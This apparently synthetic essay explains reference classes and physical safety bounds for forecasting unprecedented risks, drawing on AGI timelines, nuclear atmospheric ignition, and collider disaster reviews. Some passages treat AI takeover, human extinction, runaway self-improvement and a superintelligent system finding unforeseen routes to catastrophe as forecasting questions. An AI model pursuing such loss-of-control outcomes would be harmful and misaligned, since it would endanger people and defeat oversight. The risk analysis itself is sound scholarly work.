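# Choosing reference classes for unprecedented technological risks when no physical theory bounds them

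## What a reference class is and why a new technology strains it

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case that how often an outcome occurred in them can inform its probability in the new one. Insurers, doctors and project planners use reference classes all the time, mostly without trouble, because they have thousands of earlier drivers, patients or projects to count. A technology that nobody has built before has no earlier cases, so the forecaster has to use cases of other things, and the estimate depends heavily on which ones they choose.

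Several kinds of past cases look relevant to the question of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by the end of 2036. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money.

AGI would be software, so one could start with software projects, which tend to run over budget and schedule. *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2013) found an average cost overrun of 27% across 1,471 IT projects, but one project in six went over its budget by 200% on average and over its schedule by almost 70%. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) used a larger sample of 5,392 projects and found that cost overruns follow a power law, a distribution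 in which extreme cases are far more common than in a bell curve. For AGI, this reference class would suggest a later date than the developers' own. If a company promises AGI within five years of the end of 2026, a 70% schedule overrun would move it to the middle of 2035, and the answer to the question would still be yes. But an IT project, unlike AGI, usually aims at a kind of thing that somebody has built before.

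AGI might instead belong with the rare inventions that transformed work and society as a whole. Davidson assumes that there have been two so far, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This puts the chance of any such invention at about 1 in 130 a year, and AGI, as only one kind, must be less likely. Even at this upper limit, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2027 to 2036 is 1 − (129/130)¹⁰, or about 7%, so judging by this class, AGI probably won't arrive by then.

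A third comparison is with the emergence of a new intelligent species. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, starts from an estimate that half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) went extinct shortly after humans arrived. Humans are one of eight living great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average across great ape species is 6%. Across the roughly 450 primate species, it is 0.1%. Counting by genus instead of species raises the great ape figure to 17%. These numbers concern what happens to the existing inhabitants after a newcomer arrives, not whether it arrives by 2036, though people often bring up the comparison as if it settled both questions.

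### Where the method works

Car insurers can draw on past records that forecasters lack when a technology is new. Those records give a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class. In *Collision coverage* (2025), the Highway Loss Data Institute, a US non-profit that pools insurers' records, reports an average of 5.9 collision claims per 100 vehicles insured for a year, among models from 2022 to 2024. An insurer that knows nothing about a new customer can use that rate as its prior, the probability it gives an outcome before considering a specified body of evidence. Here the evidence is what the insurer then learns about the car and its driver.

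Suppose the car is a midsize four-door. Cars of that type generate claims at 1.38 times the average rate, so the expected figure rises to about 8 per 100. For a very large van, it would fall to a little over 3. Then the insurer learns that the driver is 17, and the quote goes up again. Weast's *Teenagers*, a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that drivers aged 16 to 19 crash more than four times as often per mile as drivers aged 20 and over.

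The insurer may misjudge this particular teenager, who could be a superb driver, and still stay in business, because premiums only have to cover claims across the whole pool of customers. It can also correct its estimates as claims come in. If 17-year-olds in vans crash more than expected, the insurer sees this in its accounts within a year or two and changes the price, without needing a theory of why teenagers crash.

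The outside view is a forecast from the statistics of similar cases, setting aside the details of the case at hand. The inside view is a forecast from a model of how that particular case works. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes an inside view of AI. According to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its original model used measurements of the length of coding task that AI systems can complete to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The revision came from observing AI itself, and no count of past inventions could have produced it.

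The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993, in an essay that Freitas-Groff quotes, that the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate when people apply both with equal skill. *You are moving out of your reference class*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that the outside view helps most when the inside model is incomplete or biased, as when people underestimate how long their own projects will take. Models of an unbuilt technology are nearly always incomplete. That is a good reason to want an outside view of AGI, but it doesn't supply the statistics that an outside view needs.

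### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any single thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. The reference class problem is that the classes an event belongs to can have different base rates, and nothing in the event itself determines which rate to use.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, adapt a formal definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek. An event e belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other. The frequency of some outcome F differs between them:

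Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂)

We can estimate both of these frequencies from samples, but not Pr(F | e), the probability for the individual event, because e happens only once.

Their illustration is a rodeo with 1,000 people in the stands, of whom ten paid. Ten of the crowd are Boy Scouts, and nine of those paid. Three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is a Canadian former scout, the only one there. Did he sneak in? As a member of the crowd he did with probability 99%, as a scout 10%, as a Canadian 33%. (Taken literally, the numbers clear him. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, only ten people paid, and Alfred is the one person in both groups. The puzzle needs a gatekeeper who knows the rates only as estimates.)

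In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist in such cases. Insurers do roughly this when they move from all drivers to teenage drivers to teenagers who drive vans. But narrowness and reliability conflict, because each added detail makes the class more relevant and leaves fewer cases in it, until a class of people identical to Alfred in every respect contains only Alfred.

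Narrowing the reference class for a new technology soon leaves no past cases. The narrowest class that contains AGI is AGI itself, which has no past members. In the species comparison, the next wider class is "species with human-level general intelligence", which has one member. The 50% figure comes from this class, but one case is too few for reliable statistics. Widening the class to great apes or primates adds cases, but they are included because they share an ancestry with humans, and a sceptic would dispute whether chimpanzees resemble AGI in any way that matters. With AGI, a forecaster must therefore give up a lot of relevance to gain even a few more cases.

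Having many cases helps the insurer in a second way. Roth and Tolbert ask what happens when two statistical models fit every known reference class equally well but still disagree about many individuals. Suppose two models predict which patients will return to a hospital. The patients to whom the first model gives a clearly higher probability than the second form a reference class of their own, and the hospital can count how many of them came back. The models' average predictions for this group differ, so at least one must be wrong, and the statistician corrects that model. Repeating the procedure shrinks the disagreement until it affects only a small share of patients. This requires a steady supply of outcomes, but "AGI by 2036" will have only one, and it will be known too late for the forecast to be useful. Roth and Tolbert accept that their method does not solve the problem of the single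 case.

### Two problems, one of which remains

Many philosophers took the reference class problem to be an objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within a class. In 2007 Hájek argued that rival theories face the same problem in different forms. Some define probability by counting equally possible cases, so the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Others treat it as the degree to which evidence supports a claim, which depends on how one describes the evidence, or as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, which depends on what counts as the same set-up.

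Hájek then separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what *the* probability of an event is when every class gives a different number. Hájek answers that an event has no probability by itself, just as Lyon has no distance until we specify a second place to measure from. A probability is always relative to a condition. Textbooks usually define the conditional probability of X given A in terms of unconditional ones, as Pr(X and A) divided by Pr(A), but Hájek treats conditional probability as basic. Alfred's 99% given that he is in the crowd and his 10% given that he was a scout are then both correct and don't contradict each other.

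The gatekeeper still has to decide whether to stop Alfred, and so has to choose which of the many correct conditional probabilities should guide belief and action. Hájek concedes that this epistemological problem remains. Davidson's forecast (Hájek was one of the reviewers) shows how large it is, giving AGI by 2036 a central probability of about 8% and a range from 1% to 18%. Davidson attributes the width of that range to the subjective judgment needed to choose classes and relate them to AGI.

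People who define a probability as a person's degree of belief still need to say which cases they had in mind when they made a forecast. The most permissive version of this view avoids the reference class problem by requiring only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. But it gives no grounds for preferring one person's 2% probability of AGI by 2036 to another's 90%, and Hájek complains that such theories leave it obscure why anyone should use probability as a guide. A stricter version tells people to match their beliefs to the known frequencies, so they still have to decide which frequencies to use. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, also concludes that reading probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem, since the hard part is to work out which objective considerations should constrain the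 belief.

### What physical theory can settle

Sometimes a forecaster doesn't need a reference class because physics already settles the question. Tested theory can rule out a feared outcome, allow it, or not cover it.

A physical bound is a result, derived from tested physical theory, that an outcome cannot happen or cannot exceed a stated size or rate. For example, conservation of energy rules out a machine that puts out more energy than it takes in, so nobody needs a base rate from past attempts to judge whether a new one will work.

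Theory permits an outcome when a derivation or an existing example shows that it can happen. Mechanics permits a large asteroid to strike the Earth and, combined with a survey of orbits, helps astronomers estimate how often to expect it. But theory often permits an outcome without providing such a rate. For example, known physics permits a crewed landing on Pluto, but that doesn't help us judge whether one will happen by 2036.

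Theory provides no guide to a risk when nobody has derived either the outcome or its impossibility, often because the theory's quantities do not describe what people fear. Physics, for example, uses mass, energy and temperature. Given a description of an AI system, no equation gives the largest number of people it could deceive.

In the last two cases, nothing known forbids the outcome. That is a weak claim about possibility, since where theory does not address the outcome, the forecaster does not even know that it can happen. Saying that the outcome is likely by 2036 is a much stronger claim and needs a different kind of evidence. Human brains are physical objects, so physics permits human-level cognition in some material. Whether a program can match it at no more than the cost of a human is a matter of engineering and economics. Davidson reports that experts regard AGI as feasible in principle,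 but still gives the possibility that it is impossible a weight of 10% in the central estimate and 20% in the low one.

### Arrival and harm

Whether and when a technology will exist is a separate question from what damage it does if it exists. Insurers routinely make a similar distinction between how often claims occur and how much each one costs. An insurer that looked only at frequency would undercharge for small sports cars. In HLDI's figures, these cars have about half the average rate of collision claims, but each claim costs more than two and a half times the average, so they are 32% more expensive to insure than a typical vehicle.

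With AI, it is easy to confuse the question of whether a system will exist with the question of what it would do. This is partly because the term "transformative AI" defines a technology by its consequences, as AI whose effect on society is comparable to or larger than that of the industrial revolution. Physics can also help with only the first question, by showing that a system is possible without showing what it would do.

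The chance that AGI arrives by 2036 and goes on to cause a given harm is the chance of arrival multiplied by the chance of that harm given arrival. As a rough sketch, multiplying the 7% ceiling from transformative inventions by the extinction shares from the species comparison gives 3.5% with the figure for humans and under 0.01% with the figure for primates. This 450-fold difference comes entirely from the choice of reference class for harm, so a better forecast of the arrival date would not reduce it.

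A forecaster who faces a technology without precedent can take the work in this order:

1. Check whether physical theory forbids the outcome.
2. If it seems to, judge how far to trust the calculation.
3. If no limit turns up, decide whether its absence is evidence of anything.
4. Choose among the rival reference classes, separately for arrival and for harm.
5. Turn the chosen classes into a prior.
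6. Update the prior on direct evidence about the technology.
7. Estimate the harm, and decide whether the result is firm enough to state as a number.

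## Checking whether physical theory rules the outcome out

Physicists have twice had to ask whether an experiment could destroy the world. In the 1940s they feared that an atomic bomb would start a fusion reaction in the air. From the 1980s onwards, the worry was that a particle collider would create an object that swallows the Earth or set off a change in empty space. Both times they used tested theory to argue that the disaster would not happen. Their calculations show what a forecaster would need in order to do the same for AI.

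### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

At a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. That energy would heat more air and cause more fusion, so the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards headed the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton.

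Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, made an early estimate of whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other. In an interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding it "just incredibly unlikely". But nobody had measured the cross section for nitrogen fusion, which is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another and determines how often they react. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Bethe expected Trinity, the first bomb test, to produce too little heat and pressure to ignite the atmosphere. Without measured cross sections, though, nobody could call ignition impossible.

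The fullest surviving calculation is a classified Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, from August 1946. They compared two rates in a mass of very hot air: how fast fusing nitrogen releases energy, and how fast the air loses energy as radiation. They called the ratio of these rates the safety factor:

safety factor = energy radiated per second ÷ energy released by fusion per second

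A reaction can sustain itself only if the factor is below 1. If the factor stays above 1 at every temperature, the hot air cools and the reaction dies out, whatever started it.

They could calculate the energy loss from known physics. At these temperatures electrons come loose from their atoms and give off X-rays when they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to the X-rays, so the energy escapes.

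The energy gain depended on the unmeasured cross section, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they lacked knowledge. They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield when the two nuclei rearrange into magnesium and helium, although other outcomes release less. They set the cross section equal to the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which assumes that nuclei react every time they touch. In one version of the calculation, they kept that value even for slow nuclei, which would almost always repel each other before touching. In another, they lowered it for slow nuclei, using George Gamow's formula for how often a particle gets through the barrier created by this repulsion.

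Even so, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose. According to the report's abstract, which Today I Found Out reprints in *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, the safety factor drops to only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV.

The safety factor of 1.6 rests on several deliberately pessimistic assumptions and applies at 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees that no bomb then under consideration could reach. Wiescher and Langanke estimate that bombs heat the air to a few million degrees. The 1946 abstract estimates that heating enough air to 10 MeV would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and carry off additional energy, which would raise the safety factor further.

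The three physicists still did not regard the matter as closed. In their last paragraphs, which the historian Alex Wellerstein highlights on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, they mentioned the "distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning" could keep itself going. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

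Bombs then grew much more powerful, and underwater tests exposed material that was denser and contained more hydrogen than air. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing cross sections, including those for nitrogen with nitrogen and oxygen with oxygen. Physicists there found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, so the margin was wider than calculated.

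In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory asked what it would take for a nuclear reaction to burn a planet. According to Wellerstein, they concluded that the Earth's air and oceans cannot sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. An ocean would need twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as ours has, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite it. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded 50 megatons.

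### What the physicists knew when they ran the test

The 1946 report is dated 14 August, thirteen months after the Trinity test, although people often treat it as the calculation that cleared the test. Wellerstein thinks the wartime reasoning was probably similar, but can't confirm it. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but Wellerstein has only seen it mentioned.

The participants' recollections differ on how certain they had been. Bethe said in 1991 that it had been "absolutely clear" before the Trinity test that the air would not ignite. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that a hydrogen bomb had no chance at all of igniting the air, and that the risk had been greater at Trinity because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller was overstating the earlier doubt to make his certainty about the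 hydrogen bomb look better. The Army exploded the Trinity bomb some years before Oak Ridge measured the cross section on which the danger depended.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the scientists with investigating a fear that other teams might have dismissed. But he objects that secrecy ruled out external review and that the people checking the danger wanted the bomb to go ahead. He suggests that the project could have set up a separate team to repeat the analysis, and a "red team" to make the strongest possible case against proceeding. Both proposals would work equally well for a dangerous AI experiment, since neither depends on the physics.

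The best-known number from this episode is a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces it to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance had exceeded roughly three in a million, but it was slightly lower. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated this limit on acceptable risk as the probability itself. Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Horgan gives the number as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

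Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not calculate a probability. Their safety factor of 1.6 compares two amounts of energy, and no formula converts it into a chance of disaster. If their physics and inputs were right, the chance was zero. The remaining risk was that they had made a mistake, and the chance of that can't be calculated from the energy balance. Anyone who cites three in a million as a precedent for estimating the risk from AI is relying on a second-hand memory of a threshold.

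### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started up, the laboratory asked four physicists to look into claims that it might cause a catastrophe. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000), covers three scenarios: a black hole, a collapse of the vacuum, and a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touches into more of itself.

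Jaffe and colleagues assessed the black hole scenario with a short theoretical calculation. An object of mass M and radius R becomes a black hole when 2GM/Rc² reaches 1, where G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. They assumed that all the energy of a collision ended up in the smallest region it could occupy, and got 10⁻²². This was so far below 1 that there was no point in refining the estimate.

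Theory was less decisive about whether the vacuum is stable. Some physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state. If so, a violent enough event could tip a small region into a lower state, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Physicists can't fully rule this out from theory alone, because they don't know enough about how forces behave at very high energies.

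They could, however, look for the same kind of collision elsewhere. Cosmic rays are fast particles that fly through space and sometimes hit one another, or hit planets and stars, with energies that match or exceed those in colliders. If such a collision could trigger a catastrophe, one of them should have done so long ago. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees counted the collisions in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which a signal moving at light speed could have reached us by now. They found about 10⁴⁷ collisions of heavy nuclei at RHIC's energies. RHIC's planners expected about 2 × 10¹¹ over its lifetime, so the chance that any of them would be the first to collapse the vacuum is at most about

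2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

That count uses iron nuclei. Nuclei as heavy as gold are much rarer in cosmic rays, so Jaffe and colleagues weakened the bound for them to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Even if that bound were a billion times too low, the correct one would be only 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Strangelets were harder to rule out. They would be dangerous only if four conditions held: strange matter was stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to matter, a collision could make one, and the lump had a negative charge, so that it attracted ordinary nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely, and compared making a strangelet in a hot collision to producing an ice cube in a furnace. Extrapolating from how often collisions stick particles together, they estimated that 10⁴⁶ collisions would produce one plausible dangerous strangelet.

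They also looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it and plenty of iron on its surface. They estimated that nuclei about as heavy as gold have hit lunar iron at RHIC's energy some 2 × 10¹⁷ times in five billion years. That is a million times the number of collisions planned for RHIC, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

### Why slow products weaken the argument

A cosmic ray that strikes the Moon hits a nucleus at rest, so the products of the collision tend to keep moving in the same direction at high speed. In a collider like RHIC, two beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so the products can come out almost at rest. A fast strangelet might break up while passing through lunar rock, while a slow one in a laboratory would survive. If collisions only make strangelets that move slowly relative to the center of mass of the two colliding nuclei, the Moon's survival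 is no evidence that RHIC is safe.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, adopted that pessimistic assumption and looked for different evidence from nature. Cosmic rays sometimes collide head-on in open space and leave slow products behind. If these included strangelets, gas clouds would sweep them up over time and collapse into stars, and each strangelet would convert its star to strange matter in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy per thousand years, which limits how often this can happen.

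Even this argument does not cover a strangelet that lived for more than about a ten-millionth of a second and then decayed. It would never reach a star, but at RHIC it could come to rest in surrounding matter before decaying. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, points out that the Brookhaven reviewers first derived very large safety factors from the survival of the Moon and other astronomical evidence, but acknowledged in a later version of their report that all such bounds could fail if strangelets had particular unfortunate properties. They argued, in effect, that nobody had a physical reason to expect those properties and that the theoretical case did not depend on the Moon. This is reasonable, but it means the safety case for strangelets rested mainly on incomplete theory.

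The same difficulty came up with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Some theories add extra dimensions of space that would make gravity far stronger at very short distances. If one of these theories is right, the black hole calculation for RHIC no longer applies, and the LHC could make microscopic black holes. Nearly all physicists expect these to evaporate at once. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) asked what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate.

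A cosmic ray needs at least 10⁸ GeV (billion electronvolts) to make the heaviest black hole that the LHC could produce, and the hole would carry the ray's momentum. If the hole had an electric charge, surrounding matter would slow it to a stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so the survival of both would be good evidence of safety. A neutral hole would barely interact and could pass through, but the LHC might occasionally make one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. The Earth's long survival under cosmic rays therefore doesn't rule out danger from neutral, stable black holes.

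Giddings and Mangano considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars. These are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole, which would then consume the star from inside. Astronomers know of such stars that are at least a billion years old.

The argument then turns to how fast a trapped black hole would grow, which depends on the distance at which gravity switches from its extra-dimensional behaviour to its ordinary behaviour. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the remaining life of the solar system to grow to a dangerous size. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance.

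| Distance at which gravity changes | Could one swallow the Earth in time? | Would old white dwarfs have survived? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 ångströms | No | Possibly |
| 15 to 200 ångströms | No | No, but they have |
| Above 200 ångströms | Possibly | No, but they have |

Giddings and Mangano replaced each uncertainty with a worst-case assumption, as the Los Alamos physicists had done. They assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star. They also assumed that the most energetic cosmic rays were heavy nuclei, despite mounting evidence that they were protons, because this lowers the number of black holes that should have hit the stars.

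A bound of this kind covers only the machine it was calculated for. When physicists proposed a collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the analysis with new production rates and additional astrophysical cases in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*.

### Why survival is weaker evidence than it looks

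Hut and Rees relied on the fact that the vacuum around us has not collapsed, but if it had, nobody would be here to notice. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue that many safety arguments do not account for this problem, which is called an observation selection effect. If vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, almost every planet would be gone, but any surviving observers would still look back on an unbroken record of survival.

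The record of nuclear testing has the same weakness. More than 2,000 nuclear explosions have occurred without igniting the atmosphere, but no one would have survived to record an ignition. The cross sections measured at Oak Ridge are better evidence, because the physicists there would have survived to record values that suggested ignition was possible.

White dwarfs pass this test too. Life on Earth doesn't depend on them, so if black holes were destroying them, astronomers would still be here to notice them missing. Tegmark and Bostrom make the same point about the other planets, from Mercury to Neptune, and about very old stars. Vacuum decay is the exception. It would arrive at the speed of light, so we could never see it destroy something else first.

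For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed. If catastrophes strike at a constant average rate of one per τ years, the chance that a region of space survives for a time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, late-forming planets are much less likely to have observers, because their regions must survive longer. Most observers should then find that their planet formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using estimates of when habitable planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out any τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and below 1.1 billion with 99.9% confidence. They rounded this to at most one catastrophe per billion years.

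To extend this limit to colliders, they used the Brookhaven review's claim that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. The annual risk from accelerators is then at most 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10³, or one in a trillion.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent disputed both steps. He argued that the formation date is informative only if a catastrophe can spoil a region before its planet has formed as well as afterwards. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet, so for asteroids the date gives no information about τ. This objection seems right for most of the dangers on Tegmark and Bostrom's list. It seems weaker for vacuum decay, the case for which they most need the argument, because vacuum decay would ruin a region of space whether or not it contained a planet.

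Kent's criticism of the second step is harder to answer. Under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, natural disasters would be only ten times as frequent as accelerator disasters, which weakens the bound to one in ten billion a year. Nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being true is well below one in a trillion, which is needed to defend a bound of one in a trillion.

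Kent also questioned whether a risk of one in a trillion a year is small enough. Multiplied by the six billion people then alive, it comes to 0.006 expected deaths a year, but that leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. A physical bound does not settle how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead, and in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent complained that hardly anyone had tried to work this out.

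### Whether AI has anything comparable

The Los Alamos physicists could compare energy gained with energy lost, without predicting how a fireball would develop, because a reaction can spread only if it releases at least as much energy as it loses. The closest counterpart in AI is the fear of runaway self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Self-improvement also has a gain and a loss, since each improvement helps with the next one but new ideas may get harder to find. One could write the two as a ratio that looks very much like the safety factor.

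Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated energy losses from the tested theory of radiation, but there is no tested theory of how hard the next discovery in AI will be. A forecaster would have to extrapolate from past research. That may be worth doing, but it would produce a forecast, not a physical bound. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy can do, but nobody has derived from this how much harm a given amount of computing can cause.

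The worst-case assumptions are even harder to copy for AI. A nucleus cannot react more often than other nuclei hit it, so assuming that every collision causes fusion sets a true upper limit on the reaction rate, and the air still cools at that limit. If we assume that an AI system is hostile to people and as persuasive and good at planning as possible, we have already assumed the disaster, so the calculation cannot rule it out. A pessimistic assumption gives a bound only when we know enough about something else in the system to show that it outweighs the assumed effect.

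The physicists also knew which process to calculate. Teller named a reaction, and Los Alamos checked it. When Dudley answered his critics in the 1970s by suggesting further reactions, they had to address those separately. Most fears about AI specify an outcome, such as human extinction or loss of control, but not the route to it. A forecaster can still check individual routes. Weaver and Wood's result applies whoever designs the bomb, so even a superintelligent AI could not set fire to the atmosphere. But ruling out one route gives little evidence about the others, and a system more capable than its designers might find routes that they never listed.

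Natural precedents offer little reassurance about AI. Many cosmic rays are more energetic than anything in a collider, so physicists could argue that if those rays had caused no disaster, colliders wouldn't either. The AI systems that people have already used safely are weaker than the ones they fear, so their record doesn't show that stronger systems would be safe. Nature has produced general intelligence once, in humans, and extinctions of large animals followed. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude dangers that only become possible after people develop a particular technology. They give engineered microbes and nanotechnology as examples, and AI belongs in the same category.

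Observer selection also applies to AI, but only to the very worst outcomes. Any living forecaster was bound to find that no AI system has killed everyone. Smaller accidents leave witnesses, so a long record with none, or a record with many, would be evidence about how likely such accidents are.

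## How far to trust a safety calculation

When Bethe called atmospheric ignition impossible, he was stating the conclusion of an argument, and good physicists sometimes get arguments wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much that possibility should change an estimate of risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its reasoning holds. Whoever has to approve the experiment needs P(X), which is

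P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its reasoning looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. The reader also thinks a catastrophe unlikely even if there is a flaw, and puts that at one in a thousand too. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so refining the physicists' result to one in a trillion would lower the total by only 0.1%. A proof of impossibility has the same limitation, because it sets P(X | A) to zero but doesn't change the second term.

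The correction matters only when the stated risk is tiny and the stakes are huge. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same two doubts would have moved it only to 9.99%. An extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths is worth people's time, unlike the same chance of a house fire.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, a flaw in a report could just as easily mean that it overstated the danger as understated it. But if a report says one in a billion, practically any other estimate will be higher. Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), an essay on LessWrong, explains which way to correct the estimate: if an argument fails, we go back towards whatever we believed before we heard it. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a billion is no likelier to win because they may have misunderstood the lottery. Their starting estimate was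 already one in a billion, and a rigged draw is no likelier to favour them than anyone else.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts that can fail. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers start from a theory of gravity. They build a model by deciding which bodies to include and what positions, speeds and masses to give them. Then they do the calculation. The theory and the model only have to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question, so Newton's mechanics will often do although Einstein improved on it. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation,

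P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

With a one in a thousand chance of failure at each stage, the whole argument fails about three times in a thousand.

Calculations can fail because of ordinary mistakes. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A bug in a search routine in Java's standard libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it only appeared with very large lists.

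Ord and colleagues illustrate a failure of theory with Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist who calculated the Earth's age from the rate at which it loses heat. His estimates ranged from about 20 million to 400 million years, but the true figure is 4.5 billion. The usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues repeat, is that nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside.

*Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007) shows that Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age because he assumed the Earth was rigid, not because he left out radioactive heat. Including that heat would hardly have changed his answer, because in 100 million years only the heat from the outermost 100 kilometres could have reached the surface by conduction. In 1895 John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, pointed out that if the interior flows, it carries heat upwards much faster,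 and the temperatures measured near the surface then fit an age of two or three billion years. Perry needed no new physics for this, since the error was in Kelvin's model of the Earth rather than in the theory he applied to it.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

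Ord and colleagues give the standard account of Bravo as their example of a failed model. The bomb's fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert, but fast neutrons made tritium from that too, and the extra tritium more than doubled the yield.

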